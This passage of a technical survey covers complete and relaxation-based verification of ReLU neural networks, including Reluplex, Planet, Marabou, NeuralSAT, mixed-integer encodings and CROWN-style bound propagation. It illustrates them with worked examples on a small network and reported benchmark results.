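Reluplex answers UNSAT only if no counterexample exists. A counterexample would satisfy the equations at every stage, and also every tightened bound, since these bounds follow from the equations and the earlier bounds. At a split, its value of z would be either at least 0 or at most 0, so it would remain in at least one branch. Simplex closes a branch only when some variable is out of bounds and no permitted change to the others can bring it back, which cannot happen in a branch that contains a counterexample. At least one branch would therefore stay open, and Reluplex would not answer UNSAT.

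Both arguments depend on exact arithmetic, but the program used double-precision numbers because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 pivots and rebuilt the tableau if the error exceeded one millionth. According to Albarghouthi's textbook, this safeguard keeps the results sound, but Katz and colleagues write that it raises confidence without guaranteeing soundness.

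### The ACAS Xu experiments of 2017

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on the 45 collision-avoidance networks, some on nearly all the networks and some on only one. The times below are totals over the networks for which the solver returned a verdict.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
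| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All hold | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Holds | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 50.1 | 548,496 |
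| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Holds | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| Far-away intruder, other network and ranges: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Holds | 5.5 | 88,520 |

The researchers judged the 35 violations in the second row to be harmless. The fault lay in the property rather than the networks, which are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory and so can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

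Making a million and a half splits takes a lot of computation, but that is a tiny fraction of the number of possible combinations. The searches also stayed shallow. The maximum depth, averaged over the networks in each row, never exceeded 69 of a possible 300 nested splits.

Proof time depended heavily on the size of the input set. In a separate test of local robustness on one network, proving that the advisory stayed the same around one input took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. Around another input, Reluplex took 609 seconds to prove robustness at δ = 0.025 but 24 seconds to find a counterexample at δ = 0.05. These times come from a 2017 prototype and are a poor guide to the speed of current tools.

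### Planet: an approximation of the whole network

Reluplex handles a ReLU it has not yet settled by letting its input and output disagree. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, took a different route with his solver Planet. A SAT solver chooses which neurons are on and which are off. Whenever it is about to make another choice, a linear solver tests whether the choices so far can still lead to a solution. For that it needs some linear description of the neurons that are still open, so Ehlers encloses each of them in a triangle. If z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, the output must satisfy

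h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle contains every value that the ReLU can produce and many that it cannot. If this looser problem has no solution, the original problem has none either, so the solver can discard every combination that extends the current choices.

Planet also includes the query when it computes the bounds, and it can repeat the computation. This is enough to settle the query on the small network with A = 2.5. Both z1 and z2 start with the range [−2, 2], so the slanted side of each triangle is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, which can be as high as 3. A sum of 2.5 is therefore still possible under these bounds, but only if x1 ≥ 0.5, and then neither z1 nor z2 can fall below −0.5. Redrawing the triangles for the range [−0.5, 2] gives h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4. The sum is now at most 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which cannot exceed 2.4, so the query is UNSAT before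 the SAT solver makes any decisions. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) runs Planet on its own toy network, where the refined bounds also prove the property before the main search starts.

Where a search is necessary, Planet learns clauses from failed attempts. Suppose that it has fixed 20 neurons and the linear problem has no solution. Usually only a few of the 20 cause the conflict, so a clause that blocks the whole combination would be correct but almost useless. Planet looks for those few using elastic filtering. It allows each neuron's constraints to be violated by some amount, called the slack, and minimises the weighted total. It then forbids slack for the neuron that needed the most and solves again, repeating this until the problem has no solution. The neurons whose slack was forbidden are enough to explain the conflict, and the learned clause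 names only those.

Planet also accepts max-pooling, a step in many image networks that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. Reluplex does not support it directly, so Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-Reluplex*, run Reluplex only on the last, fully connected layers of a digit classifier. For one handwritten 6, they proved that the label stays the same if each of the values entering those layers changes by up to 0.2, and found a counterexample labelled 5 at 0.3. These values are features extracted by the earlier layers rather than pixels, so the proof does not directly cover a box of images, and the counterexample may not correspond to any image. The researchers try to compute a matching image backwards through the layers and discard the counterexample if the constraints conflict. Their rule for undoing max-pooling can only lower values, so they still have to run any image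 they recover through the full network to confirm that it is a counterexample.

### Marabou and the satellite classifiers

Marabou, the direct successor of Reluplex, began as a complete rewrite with its own linear programming engine and only limited reasoning about the network as a whole, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). The current tool is much more general. Longuet and colleagues note that it supports both piecewise linear and other activation functions, though runs with the latter may be inconclusive.

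Each of the satellite fault classifiers has ten ReLUs, so a query has at most 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, and even the worst case is manageable. For one recording of a fault labelled C1 (type C, lowest urgency), Marabou found a counterexample that the network labels C2, with random noise of only 0.5 percent of the signal's amplitude. Scaling a whole recording by more than 2 percent also changed many classifications, but removing up to half of the data points made little difference for most classes.

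The researchers then went beyond robustness around single recordings and tried to prove that every input meeting certain conditions gets the same label. Each input is a histogram that summarises how the friction in the wheel jumps over time. A box alone was too crude a condition, because the boxes for different classes overlap. Marabou accepts any linear constraint on the inputs, so they also limited a weighted sum of the histogram's bars. Every histogram inside the C1 box with a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83 provably gets the label C1. They obtained similar proofs for C3 and for "no fault of type C".

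These proofs cover most of the recorded cases. The limits for C1 leave out 30 of the recorded histograms, or 11 percent, while those for C3 leave out none. The solver can only check conditions that someone proposes, and the researchers found none that worked for C2 or for any class of the other network.

### NeuralSAT: learning from failed cases

Much of the speed of modern SAT solvers comes from learned clauses. In *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) argue that Reluplex and Planet gave up most of this advantage when they moved the case splits out of the SAT solver and into the linear part. They add that Marabou computes bounds for the network but does not learn clauses. Their criticism of Reluplex and Planet fits Reluplex better, since Planet, by Ehlers's account, learns clauses and keeps them when the search restarts.

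NeuralSAT uses a DPLL(T) search to decide whether each neuron is on or off, with one Boolean variable per neuron. Its theory solver combines linear programming with bound propagation, which pushes ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer. Bound propagation takes far less computation than solving a linear problem for each neuron. The initial Boolean clauses state only that each neuron is on or off, so any information that narrows the search has to come from failed cases and from the bounds.

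On the small network with A = 2.5, a run could go like this:

1. With both neurons open, the triangle bounds allow B to reach 3. That decides nothing, so the solver tries neuron 2 off.
2. Now B is just h1, which is at most 2. The case fails. Only the choice for neuron 2 was involved, so the solver learns the clause "neuron 2 is on" and withdraws the choice.
3. Unit propagation applies the clause at once. The bound on B is still 3, so the solver tries neuron 1 off. B is then x1 − x2, at most 2, and the solver learns "neuron 1 is on".
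4. With both neurons on, B is 2·x1, at most 2. This case fails as well. Learned clauses forced both settings, so there is no choice left to reverse, and the answer is UNSAT.

The clause from step 2 removed two of the four combinations because the failure did not depend on neuron 1. The plain loop would have tried and blocked them separately. This saves only one case here, but in a network with 300 ReLUs, a clause about two neurons removes a quarter of all combinations.

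NeuralSAT can also restart, dropping all its choices but keeping the clauses it has learned. A search that began with an unhelpful neuron can then try neurons in a better order without repeating combinations of choices already ruled out. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer report that clause learning and restarts together let the tool verify 53 percent more problems on a difficult benchmark.

Bounds can also fix a neuron without a split, because after some choices the range of its input may no longer include both signs. A follow-up paper, *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* by Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), extends this idea. In its worked example, bound propagation puts one neuron's input between −0.16 and 0.9. A linear program then raises the lower limit to 0, so the neuron is on and needs no decision. The extended solver, VeriStable, also explores several branches in parallel.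 The developers later added this feature to NeuralSAT itself, according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). They report that VeriStable solves 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT in their own tests, but these partly used a new benchmark they had created, so the factor may not hold for other networks.

Solvers like these are hard to classify as either satisfiability or optimisation methods. NeuralSAT rejects a case when an upper bound on a rival's score is too low, which is equivalent to a positive lower bound on the margin.

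### Binarised networks: no real numbers at all

The linear solver is unnecessary for binarised networks, in which the weights and the values passed between hidden layers are all +1 or −1. A neuron outputs +1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold. These networks use little memory and run fast on simple hardware, but are usually somewhat less accurate. Narodytska and colleagues showed in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2018) how to translate them exactly into Boolean formulas.

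The translation rests on counting. Take a neuron with weights +1, −1 and +1, a threshold of 0, and inputs a, b and c, where "true" stands for +1. Each input that agrees with its weight adds 1 to the sum, and each one that disagrees subtracts 1. With k agreements the sum is 2k − 3, so the neuron outputs +1 exactly when k is at least 2. In other words, at least two of "a", "not b" and "c" must be true, which three clauses express:

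(a or not b) and (a or c) and (not b or c).

Three more clauses describe the opposite case, in which the neuron outputs −1. Listing every clause is infeasible for larger neurons, because "at least 50 of 100" would take about 10^29 clauses. Narodytska and colleagues avoided this by adding helper variables that keep a running count. Jia and Rinard, in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), instead extended a SAT solver to handle such counting constraints directly. They also trained networks with many weights set to zero, which leaves fewer inputs to count.

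These layers introduce no rounding error because their sums are whole numbers. A sum of 100 terms, each +1 or −1, is a whole number between −100 and 100, and a computer adds such numbers exactly in any order. The trained threshold may be a fraction such as 3.7, but a whole number is at least 3.7 exactly when it is at least 4, so rounding the threshold up beforehand changes no output. The Boolean formula therefore describes the same function as the running program, which is not true of a ReLU network with real-valued weights.

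The formula matches the network exactly only in the parts that compute with whole numbers. Many binarised networks take ordinary pixel values in their first layer or rescale the scores in their last, and either step can reintroduce rounding. To keep the match exact, the designer has to restrict the inputs to a fixed set of levels and make the deployed program use the same whole-number thresholds as the formula. The SAT solver may still have a very large search to do, since counting constraints over hundreds of inputs are themselves hard to solve.

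## Computing the smallest margin with mixed-integer programming

In a ReLU network with real-valued weights, a variable d that must be 0 or 1 can represent whether a ReLU is off or on. Minimising the margin over the input set then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Efficient general-purpose solvers for such programs already exist and can compute this minimum.

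### A ReLU with a switch

Take a neuron with input z and output h = ReLU(z), and suppose that z lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u for every input in the set. Let d = 1 mean that the neuron is on and d = 0 that it is off. In both states h is at least 0 and at least z. The upper limit depends on the state: h ≤ 0 if the neuron is off, and h ≤ z if it is on. Two constraints containing d switch between these limits, which gives the full encoding:

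h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·d, h ≤ z − l(1 − d), with d equal to 0 or 1.

| Constraint | With d = 0 | With d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 | h ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ z | h ≥ z | h ≥ z |
| h ≤ u·d | h ≤ 0 | h ≤ u, which excludes nothing |
| h ≤ z − l(1 − d) | h ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing | h ≤ z |
| Together | h = 0 and z ≤ 0 | h = z and z ≥ 0 |

The two columns correspond to the two pieces of the ReLU, so the encoding is exact. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) prove exactness in the same way in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. The encoding is of the big-M type, named after the large constant M that many versions use in place of −l and u.

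In the small network, z1 and z2 both range over [−2, 2], and only the margin against B matters. The whole program is:

minimise 2.5 − h1 − h2, subject to

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- for each neuron i: h_i ≥ 0, h_i ≥ z_i, h_i ≤ 2·d_i, h_i ≤ z_i + 2(1 − d_i), and d_i is 0 or 1.

### How the solver closes the gap

The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and lets d1 and d2 take any value from 0 to 1. This leaves an ordinary linear problem that allows everything the network can do and more, so its minimum is a lower bound on the smallest margin. If some d comes out fractional, the solver splits the problem into one case with d = 0 and one with d = 1, and bounds each case in the same way. On the small network it could solve these five linear problems:

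| Fixed so far | Minimum | Input | d1 and d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 and 0.5 |
| d2 = 0 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 and 0 |
| d2 = 1 | −0.5 | (1, −1) | 0.5 and 1 |
| d2 = 1, d1 = 0 | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0 and 1 |
| d2 = 1, d1 = 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 |

The real network cannot produce the first solution. At (1, 1), z2 is 0, but the constraints allow h2 = 1 when d2 = 0.5. Running the network on that input gives a true margin of 0.5, which is an upper bound on the minimum, so the smallest margin lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The margin cannot go below 0.5 when d2 = 0, so the solver stops exploring that case and splits the other one. Both resulting cases also have a minimum of 0.5, so the lower bound now equals the upper bound and the smallest margin is exactly 0.5.

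The solver can stop earlier if it only needs to reach a verdict. With A = 3.5, the first linear problem gives a lower bound of 0.5, which already proves the requirement, although the true smallest margin is 1.5. With A = 1.5, the network's margin at (1, 1) is −0.5, so the first input is already a counterexample, although the lower bound is still −1.5. Bunel and colleagues add this shortcut by setting the best known margin to 0 at the start. The search then discards every case with a lower bound above 0 and ends as soon as it finds a margin below 0. However, the bound or margin must be clearly above or below 0, because solvers accept small violations of their constraints.

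Tjeng and colleagues use a mixed-integer program either to test whether any input in the set is misclassified or to find the misclassified input closest to a given image. Neither version minimises the margin, and both use the same encoding of the ReLUs.

### Why the bounds matter

Any valid l and u give the same minimum, but loose bounds can make the solver do more work. Suppose the solver knows only that z1 and z2 lie between −100 and 100. If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the encoding reduces to the triangle that Ehlers used in Planet, whose upper side is h ≤ (z + 100)/2 for these bounds. Adding the two neurons gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 100, which can reach 101, so the first lower bound on the margin is 2.5 − 101 = −98.5, compared with −0.5 for the true bounds of −2 and 2. With the true bounds, the solver could close the case d2 = 0 immediately. With the loose bounds, that case has a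 lower bound of −48.5 and needs another split, and the solver has to check all four combinations of d1 and d2.

Bounds that are too narrow are worse, because they make the answer wrong. With u = 0.5 for both neurons, the program would exclude every input at which z1 or z2 exceeds 0.5. The solver would return a minimum of 1.5 and could not detect the error.

Before building the program, a verifier therefore has to compute bounds for every neuron. Interval arithmetic does this quickly by combining the extreme values of the previous layer. It is exact for the first layer, where the inputs vary independently, but in later layers it combines extremes that cannot occur together. Minimising and maximising z over the relaxed program for the preceding layers gives tighter bounds, but requires solving two linear problems per neuron.

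Tjeng and colleagues save time by tightening bounds progressively. They start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only on neurons that are still unstable. Suppose the small network had another neuron with input h1 + h2 − 3.5. Interval arithmetic bounds h1 and h2 above by 2 each, so this input could be as high as 0.5 and the neuron looks unstable. Linear programming shows that h1 + h2 is at most 3, so the input is at most −0.5. The neuron is therefore always off, and the verifier replaces its output with zero. The true maximum is −1.5, but finding it would not improve the mixed-integer program further.

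A neuron that is always on needs no switch either, since h = z. If x1 lies in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.4, 0.4], both z1 and z2 are at least 0.1. The small network is then linear on the whole input set, and one linear program gives the exact minimum. Bounds can also rule out rival classes. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 on C's score, below A's constant score of 2.5, so the verifier can drop C before the search begins.

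To measure what these steps contribute, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time, on an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The complete method took 3.5 seconds per image on average, nearly all of it spent computing bounds. Going straight to linear programming took 7.8 seconds. Using bounds valid for all possible images, instead of for the box around the given image, took 58 seconds, plus a one-off hour of preparation. Replacing l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, had the largest effect. The average rose to 4,598 seconds, about 1,300 times as long, and 3 percent of the images timed out. Three of the four earlier integer-programming verifiers they discuss used this symmetric form.

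### Exact answers for image classifiers

The main experiments, first posted in 2017 and published in 2019, covered MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The verifier used the commercial solver Gurobi on eight CPU cores and could search for up to 1,200 seconds per image. Most of the networks had been trained to resist small perturbations, either on adversarial examples or by minimising a provable bound on the worst-case loss.

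| Network | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Largest change per pixel | Violated | Undecided | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, bound training | 4,804 | 121 | 0.1 | 4.38% | 0 | 3.5 |
| Same design, trained for 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 0.4 | 48.98% | 0 | 5.1 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, bound training | 48,064 | 312 | 0.1 | 2.73% | 0.01% | 46 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 0.1 | 4.21% | 3.00% | 136 |
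| MNIST, two layers of 200, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 0.1 | 9.74% | 0 | 3.7 |
| MNIST, one layer of 500, bound training | 500 | 298 | 0.1 | 14.36% | 16.45% | 312 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, bound training | 6,244 | 371 | 2/255 | 49.84% | 0.36% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, bound training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 8/255 | 77.29% | 0.31% | 15 |

The network must output the correct label, so "violated" includes images that it misclassifies without any change. The verifier proved robustness for all images that were neither violated nor undecided. The first row contains the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier at this perturbation size.

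Total size predicted difficulty poorly. The network with a single layer of 500 neurons was the hardest in the table. More than half of its neurons were unstable, and no rival class was removed in advance. In the first network, the bounds settled over 95 percent of the images without any splitting. The number of unstable neurons did not fully explain difficulty either. The residual network had the most unstable neurons but took only 15 seconds per image, and bounds ruled out about seven of its ten classes on average.

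The claim of verifying over 100,000 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any earlier complete verifier, is also based on that residual network. The claim deserves some caution because the network mislabels 73 percent of the test images before anyone perturbs them, and each of those images is already a counterexample. The verifier left about 1.1 percent of the correctly labelled images undecided, which is still a good result, but few people would want to use a network this inaccurate.

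The comparison with Reluplex used much smaller networks, with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons and ordinary training. The integer program found the closest misclassified image two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another group's paper, so hardware differences may account for some of the gap, though hardly for a factor of 100. They also compared the exact distances with lower bounds from incomplete methods, and the best of those bounds was less than half the true value.

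Exact answers also showed how much an attack can miss. On the network trained for changes of 0.4, projected gradient descent found counterexamples for 39.22 percent of the images, but counterexamples existed for 48.98 percent. It missed them most often when the closest counterexample lay near the edge of the allowed box.

On the single-layer network, the exact method timed out on 372 images that an incomplete verifier matched to the network's training method could prove robust. Zeroing the smallest 80 percent of the weights in the network's first layer and the smallest 25 percent in its second reduced the share of undecided images from 16.45 to 3.23 percent, while the ordinary test error rose only from 4.18 to 4.22 percent. Results also depended on the solver, and with the open-source GLPK in place of Gurobi, the method timed out on almost 4 percent of the images in the first row.

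### Tighter formulations

The encoding above is as tight as possible if it uses only z and its bounds. But z is a weighted sum of inputs that have their own bounds, which the encoding does not use. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) illustrate the resulting loss in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* with a neuron that adds its inputs. With two inputs in [−1, 1], this is neuron 1 of the small network. At the input (1, −1), z1 is 0, so h1 must be 0, but the relaxed encoding allows h1 = 1 with d1 = 0.5. This error grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

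A formulation is sharp if its relaxation allows only averages of points that the neuron can produce. It is ideal if, in addition, every corner of the relaxed region has whole-number values for the switches. The usual encoding is ideal for a ReLU with a single input variable, but it is generally not even sharp for a ReLU applied to a weighted sum of several inputs that range over a box.

The remedy is to add inequalities that include individual inputs. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, neuron 1 always satisfies h1 ≤ 1 + x2. The same reasoning gives h2 ≤ 1 − x2 for neuron 2. Adding the two inequalities gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the first linear problem now has a minimum of 0.5, and the search ends without any splits.

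A neuron with n inputs can have up to 2^n such inequalities, too many to write down. Anderson and colleagues solve the linear problem, look for an inequality that the current solution violates, add it and solve again. Finding a violated inequality takes time proportional to n. They report that a few rounds of this speed up Gurobi by orders of magnitude on MNIST verification problems. But the theory covers one neuron at a time, and combining ideal formulations for all the neurons does not in general give an ideal formulation of the network.

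### Fewer switches

Leaving out some of the switches also makes the program easier. Xu and colleagues derive a rule for this in their SART paper by writing ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2. If we keep class C in the small network as an example, the margin against C is 2.5 − h1 + h2. Minimising this pushes h2 down until it meets one of the constraints h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ z2, where it equals ReLU(z2), so d2 is unnecessary. But h1 has a minus sign, so minimising pushes it up, and d1 is needed to stop it at ReLU(z1). In the margin against B, both h1 and h2 have minus signs, so the rule removes neither switch.

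The researchers claim to save 50 percent of the switches for the last hidden layer. This is the saving across the lower-bound and upper-bound calculations combined, because each weight has the favourable sign in one of the two. A margin query needs only the lower bound, so its saving depends on the signs of the weights. Earlier layers keep all their switches because their outputs enter further constraints. To save switches there too, the researchers' verifier, LayerABS, treats each layer in turn as the last one while it tightens the bounds.

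Xu and colleagues also claim that no complete method can use fewer switches unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The proof is in their supplementary material, but the claim seems too strong. With half as many switches, the search would still be exponential in the worst case, which is compatible with P ≠ NP.

The experiments used ten small networks, with 5 to 10 layers of 50 to 200 neurons, and 100 images for each. With a limit of 2,000 seconds, the new encoding reduced the number of timeouts by one to six per network. Average time fell by 1.8 to 23.5 percent with timeouts included, and by 10 to 34 percent without them. On seven hard cases with a longer limit, the new encoding was 1.3 to 2.6 times as fast. The paper's "standard" encoding uses the symmetric constant M. Xu and colleagues attribute this form to Tjeng and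 colleagues, who used separate bounds and found the symmetric version far slower. The new encoding also uses M, so the test isolates the effect of removing switches, but the gain over a well-built standard program could be different.

On the largest network, LayerABS timed out on 25 images, compared with 47 for MIPVerify, the tool by Tjeng and colleagues. Most of this improvement comes from its three-stage procedure rather than its encoding. LayerABS first tries fast bound propagation, then encodes only the last two layers exactly, and solves the full mixed-integer program only if both fail. With the standard encoding in the same three stages, it timed out on 26 images. Across the six networks in this test, changing the encoding prevented at most two timeouts per hundred images.

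The paper also reports a timeout rate up to 40 percentage points lower than that of β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound. This comparison probably understates how well β-CROWN can perform. Its runs found no counterexamples on any of the six networks, although LayerABS found 12 on one of them, and using a graphics processor did not make the β-CROWN runs noticeably faster.

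### Where verifiers use integer programming now

LayerABS was not among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Integer programming mostly appeared there as one component among several. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics processors. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, it also uses the encoding of Tjeng and colleagues on smaller networks, with hidden-neuron bounds computed by its own propagation method. The runner-up, vibecheck, includes an integer-programming solver among its techniques. Bright, in seventh place, starts with branch and bound and can pass individual subproblems to an integer program.

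## Proving a positive margin with relaxations

The integer-programming search starts by solving a linear problem without the whole-number requirement, which gives a lower bound on the smallest margin. Many verifiers compute such a bound first because it takes far less time than an exact answer and often suffices to prove that the margin is positive.

A relaxation's minimum never exceeds the smallest margin, so the requirement is proved if the minimum is positive and undecided otherwise. In the small network, the smallest margin is A − 2 but the triangle relaxation gives A − 3, so the relaxation proves the requirement only when A exceeds 3. It gives a negative value both for A = 2.5, where the requirement holds, and for A = 1.5, where it fails.

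Wong and Kolter's *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) uses the same one-sided test to detect adversarial examples. The test flags an input whenever the relaxation cannot rule out a change of class, so it catches every adversarial example of the size considered but also flags some harmless inputs.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic can bound the margin as well as the hidden neurons. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the lower bound of each value with a positive weight and the upper bound of each value with a negative weight. For the upper bound it does the reverse. A ReLU turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

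In the small network, z1 and z2 lie in [−2, 2], so h1 and h2 lie in [0, 2]. The two margins are then at least

- against B: 2.5 − h1 − h2 ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5
- against C: 2.5 − h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5 − 2 + 0 = 0.5.

The bound against C is exact, since the margin is 0.5 at (1, 1). The bound against B is off by 2 because it is computed with h1 and h2 both equal to 2, which would require z1 + z2 = 4. But z1 + z2 is 2·x1, which never exceeds 2.

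The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice, and the method extends easily to other operations. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) study systems in which a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications processes the networks' outputs. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars ahead, another chooses between accelerating and braking, and the circuit computes the probability that the choice obeys the safety rules. Finding the circuit's exact range can require trying 2^n combinations of lower and upper bounds for n network outputs. Interval arithmetic needs only one pass through the circuit but gives a looser range.

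### The triangle and linear bound propagation

The triangle relaxation from Planet bounds each neuron's output in terms of its input. In the small network, the slanted sides h ≤ z/2 + 1 give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the margin against B is at least −0.5. This is better than −1.5 because x2 cancels in z1 + z2. The bound against C stays at 0.5.

Finding the minimum over all the triangles requires solving a linear program. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, avoids this by using only one line above and one line below each ReLU. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the slanted side of the triangle. The lower line gives the bound h ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. This bound always holds because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

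CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by a line. To get a lower bound on the margin, use the lower line where the weight is positive and the upper line where it is negative.
3. Write the inputs of that layer in terms of the previous layer's outputs, collect the weights, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
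4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the input set.

When the input region is a box, the last step needs no solver. The linear function is smallest when each input is at the end of its range that lowers the function. The minimum is therefore the function's value at the centre of the box minus the sum, over all inputs, of the weight's absolute value times half the width of the input's range.

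Against B both outputs have weight −1, so both need their upper lines:

2.5 − h1 − h2 ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5.

This matches the linear program. In a deeper network, the verifier must first bound every hidden neuron, which it does by treating each one in turn as if it were the output.

Zhang and colleagues' method also covers smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which have no exact piecewise linear encoding. They report that it handles a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, always makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. Zhang and colleagues' method can choose the slope of the lower line freely, which enlarged the region they could prove safe by up to 26 percent.

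### Choosing the slopes

The margin against C contains h2 with a positive weight, so CROWN has to choose a lower slope α for neuron 2:

2.5 − h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) + α·z2 = 1.5 + (α − 0.5)·x1 − (α + 0.5)·x2.

Over the box, the minimum is 1.5 − |α − 0.5| − (α + 0.5). For every α up to 0.5, this equals 0.5, the exact answer. For larger α it equals 1.5 − 2α, which falls to −0.5 at α = 1. A poorly chosen slope can therefore make the proof fail, but it can never lead to a false proof.

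| Method | Lower bound against B | Lower bound against C |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Triangle, solved as a linear program | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| CROWN with α = 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| CROWN with α of 0.5 or less | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| True smallest margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every slope gives a sound bound, so the verifier can search for slopes that give a tighter one. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does this by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. (The paper's printed formula takes the minimum over the slopes, but the tightest lower bound is the maximum.) In the example, the gradient at α = 1 is −2, so the search lowers α, and any step that takes it to 0.5 or below recovers the exact bound. Changing the slopes doesn't improve the bound against B, because that calculation uses no lower lines.

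With more than one hidden layer, slope optimisation can give tighter bounds than a linear program. Suppose a neuron in the second layer receives 2.5 − h1 + h2, the margin against C, as its input. With α = 1, its computed range is [−0.5, 4.5], so it appears unstable. A linear program built on that range lets the neuron output up to 0.9 when its input is 0.5. The program cannot tighten this range, because l and u are constants in it, and turning them into variables would make it non-linear. With α at 0.5 or less, the lower bound rises to 0.5, so the neuron is always on and needs no relaxation.

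In the example that Xu and colleagues plot, the optimised bound starts well below the linear program's bound but soon rises above it. Rebuilding the linear program with the improved ranges makes its bound slightly tighter than the optimised one again, but the slope search takes between a tenth and a hundredth of the time on a graphics processor.

The 2026 competition gives some idea of how well these methods work by themselves. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and otherwise returns "unknown". According to Ladner and colleagues, it came ninth of 13 without a graphics processor. Part of its score comes from finding counterexamples, but the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had removed the images that plain CROWN could prove, so the ranking understates how often a simple relaxation is enough.

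### Stopping early without losing soundness

The slope α is also a weight for combining constraints. The triangle puts two lower limits on neuron 2, h2 ≥ z2 and h2 ≥ 0. Multiplying the first by α and the second by 1 − α and adding them gives h2 ≥ α·z2, which is CROWN's lower line. Duality extends this weighting to a whole optimisation problem. The verifier multiplies each constraint by a weight, adds the weighted constraints to the objective, and minimises the new objective without enforcing the constraints. The result never exceeds the true minimum, whatever the weights, as long as those on inequalities are not negative. This property is called weak duality.

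A dual method approaches the minimum from below, so it can safely stop as soon as its bound is positive. An ordinary solver can approach the minimum from above, in which case its intermediate values don't prove that the minimum is positive. For example, suppose A = 1.5 and such a solver stops at the origin, where both hidden neurons output 0. The value there is 1.5, which is positive, but the requirement fails at (1, 0).

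Wong and Kolter chose the weights by a fixed rule and got a valid bound from one backward pass through the network. In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues optimised the weights instead. They described their method as "anytime" because every intermediate result is a valid bound. They bounded the largest violation from above, which is equivalent to bounding the smallest margin from below.

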